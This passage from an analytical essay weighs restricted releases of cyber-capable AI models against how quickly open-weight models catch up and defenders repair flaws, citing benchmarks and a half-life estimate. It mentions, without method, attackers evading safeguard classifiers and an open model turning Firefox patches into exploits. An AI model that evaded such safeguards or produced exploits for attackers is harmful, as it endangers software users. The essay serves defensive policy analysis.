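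The admission criteria almost reversed between 2021 and 2026. OpenAI had wanted people who would explore many uses, but the developers in 2026 knew what they wanted done, so they chose people who had a narrow job and could prove it. Rejected applicants have a clearer reason under the newer criteria, but an unknown researcher with an original idea might have had a better chance under the old ones.

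Developers have also become more precise about what they withhold. The Codex beta kept people off the API whatever they wanted to use it for. Fable 5.2 gives people with harmless uses, such as generating knitting patterns, nearly everything that Mythos 5.2 offers. This approach restricts harmless uses less, but it depends on classifiers that attackers can try to evade, a problem that companies avoid if they don't release a model at all.

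Neither developer has published a measurable condition for ending its restrictions. Anthropic judged its safeguards ready in June, but restricted access continued, and each new model has come with a new restricted version. OpenAI expects to widen access as it gets better at verifying users and monitoring misuse, but it has not given a date or an error rate. The Codex beta was, at least in name, a temporary stage before general release, while tiered access looks more like a permanent way of selling models.

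### Whether the head start is long enough

A restriction does not need to last for ever to be useful. It works if defenders find and repair enough flaws before attackers get a similar model. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the speed of repair. Let *T* be the length of the head start and *h* the time defenders need to close half of the remaining flaws, including the time users take to install the fixes. If repairs continue at a steady pace, the share of flaws still open at the end is

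$$R = 2^{-T/h}$$

If defenders halve the number of open flaws every month, about 1% remain after a head start of six and a half months. If halving takes three months, 22% remain, and if it takes two years, 83% remain. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, and real software varies much more than a single value of *h* suggests.

#### How soon others catch up

On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. The leading open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In May, Epoch AI had put the gap in general ability at an average of four months since January. Open models therefore seem to catch up more slowly in cybersecurity, although the two estimates come from different months.

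Other measurements are broadly similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a Lyptus Research estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by 5.7 months, based on how long the tasks they can handle would take people. Lyptus also found that this task length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open model should be able to handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one can.

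UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, but only those from nearly seven months earlier on simulated networks. AISI did less testing on the networks and considered that result weaker evidence. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cybersecurity at its release, but was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

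GLM-5.3, an open model, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which requires working exploits, it scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to Z.ai's results in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On these tests, GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. This helps defenders, who need to find flaws and can often repair them without a full exploit.

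If the gap of six to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, a downloadable equivalent would have been due in October or November 2026. Open models may take longer to match such a large jump, but the estimate is still sensible for planning because a defender who wrongly assumes a longer delay cannot make up the lost preparation time.

Z.ai also tried to give defenders a head start. It first let selected security partners use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports, and delayed publishing the weights by two weeks for safety tests and improvements. Two weeks may be enough to repair one urgent flaw, but it is much too short to search a large program carefully.

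Open models are also cheap. One attempt at AISI's simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models that performed about as well. AISI reported that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open models.

#### How long repairs take

Anthropic wrote in April that defending the world's computer systems "might take years", while AI would improve substantially within months. By its own account, defenders' head start could end before they finish the work. In the same announcement, Anthropic reported thousands of vulnerabilities but confirmed repairs only for its three examples. Volunteers who maintain software in their spare time may suddenly receive more reports than they can read.

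Repairs can go quickly where people and tools are available. OpenAI reported that Codex Security, its product for finding and fixing flaws, had contributed to more than 3,000 repairs of critical or high-severity vulnerabilities by mid-April, shortly after its wider launch. That total and the number of autumn fixes to Linux show that a few months of repair time can be useful. But the argument for delay depends on the share of dangerous flaws that remain, which neither figure measures.

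Publishing a fix can put users at risk. Open-source developers often post the corrected code before sending users an update, and anyone can compare it with the old version to find the flaw. Until the update arrives, ordinary users can do little to protect themselves. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

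Restricting Mythos 5.2 cannot prevent this, because GLM-5.3 is already available to download. A better response is to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it. Developers can prepare the update before they publish the corrected code, and users can turn on automatic updates. If defenders use restricted models to find many more flaws without making these changes, they will also publish many more fixes for attackers to study.

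Defenders can also lose their head start before open models catch up. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only two months after Mythos Preview, so an attacker who defeated Fable 5's safeguards would not have had to wait for an open-weight equivalent. Stolen accounts could end the head start even sooner. If open models keep their current pace, the six to seven months are therefore close to the longest delay defenders can expect, and they will get all of it only if the safeguards on public models hold.

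In June, Uren (2026) concluded in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that powerful attack abilities could no longer be kept from malicious people. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had just urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren is right that restriction cannot replace preparation, but calling the debate moot goes too far while the strongest closed models are months ahead at writing exploits, since developers can repair a browser or an operating system kernel in that time. In February, OpenAI similarly expected limits on access to matter most at first and support for defenders to become more important as the abilities spread.

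Those months help some organisations more than others, because many small ones are slow to install fixes. Restricted access is most useful when the first organisations given access repair widely used software and deliver the fixes automatically. It helps much less with old equipment that nobody maintains, however long developers keep their best models from the public.
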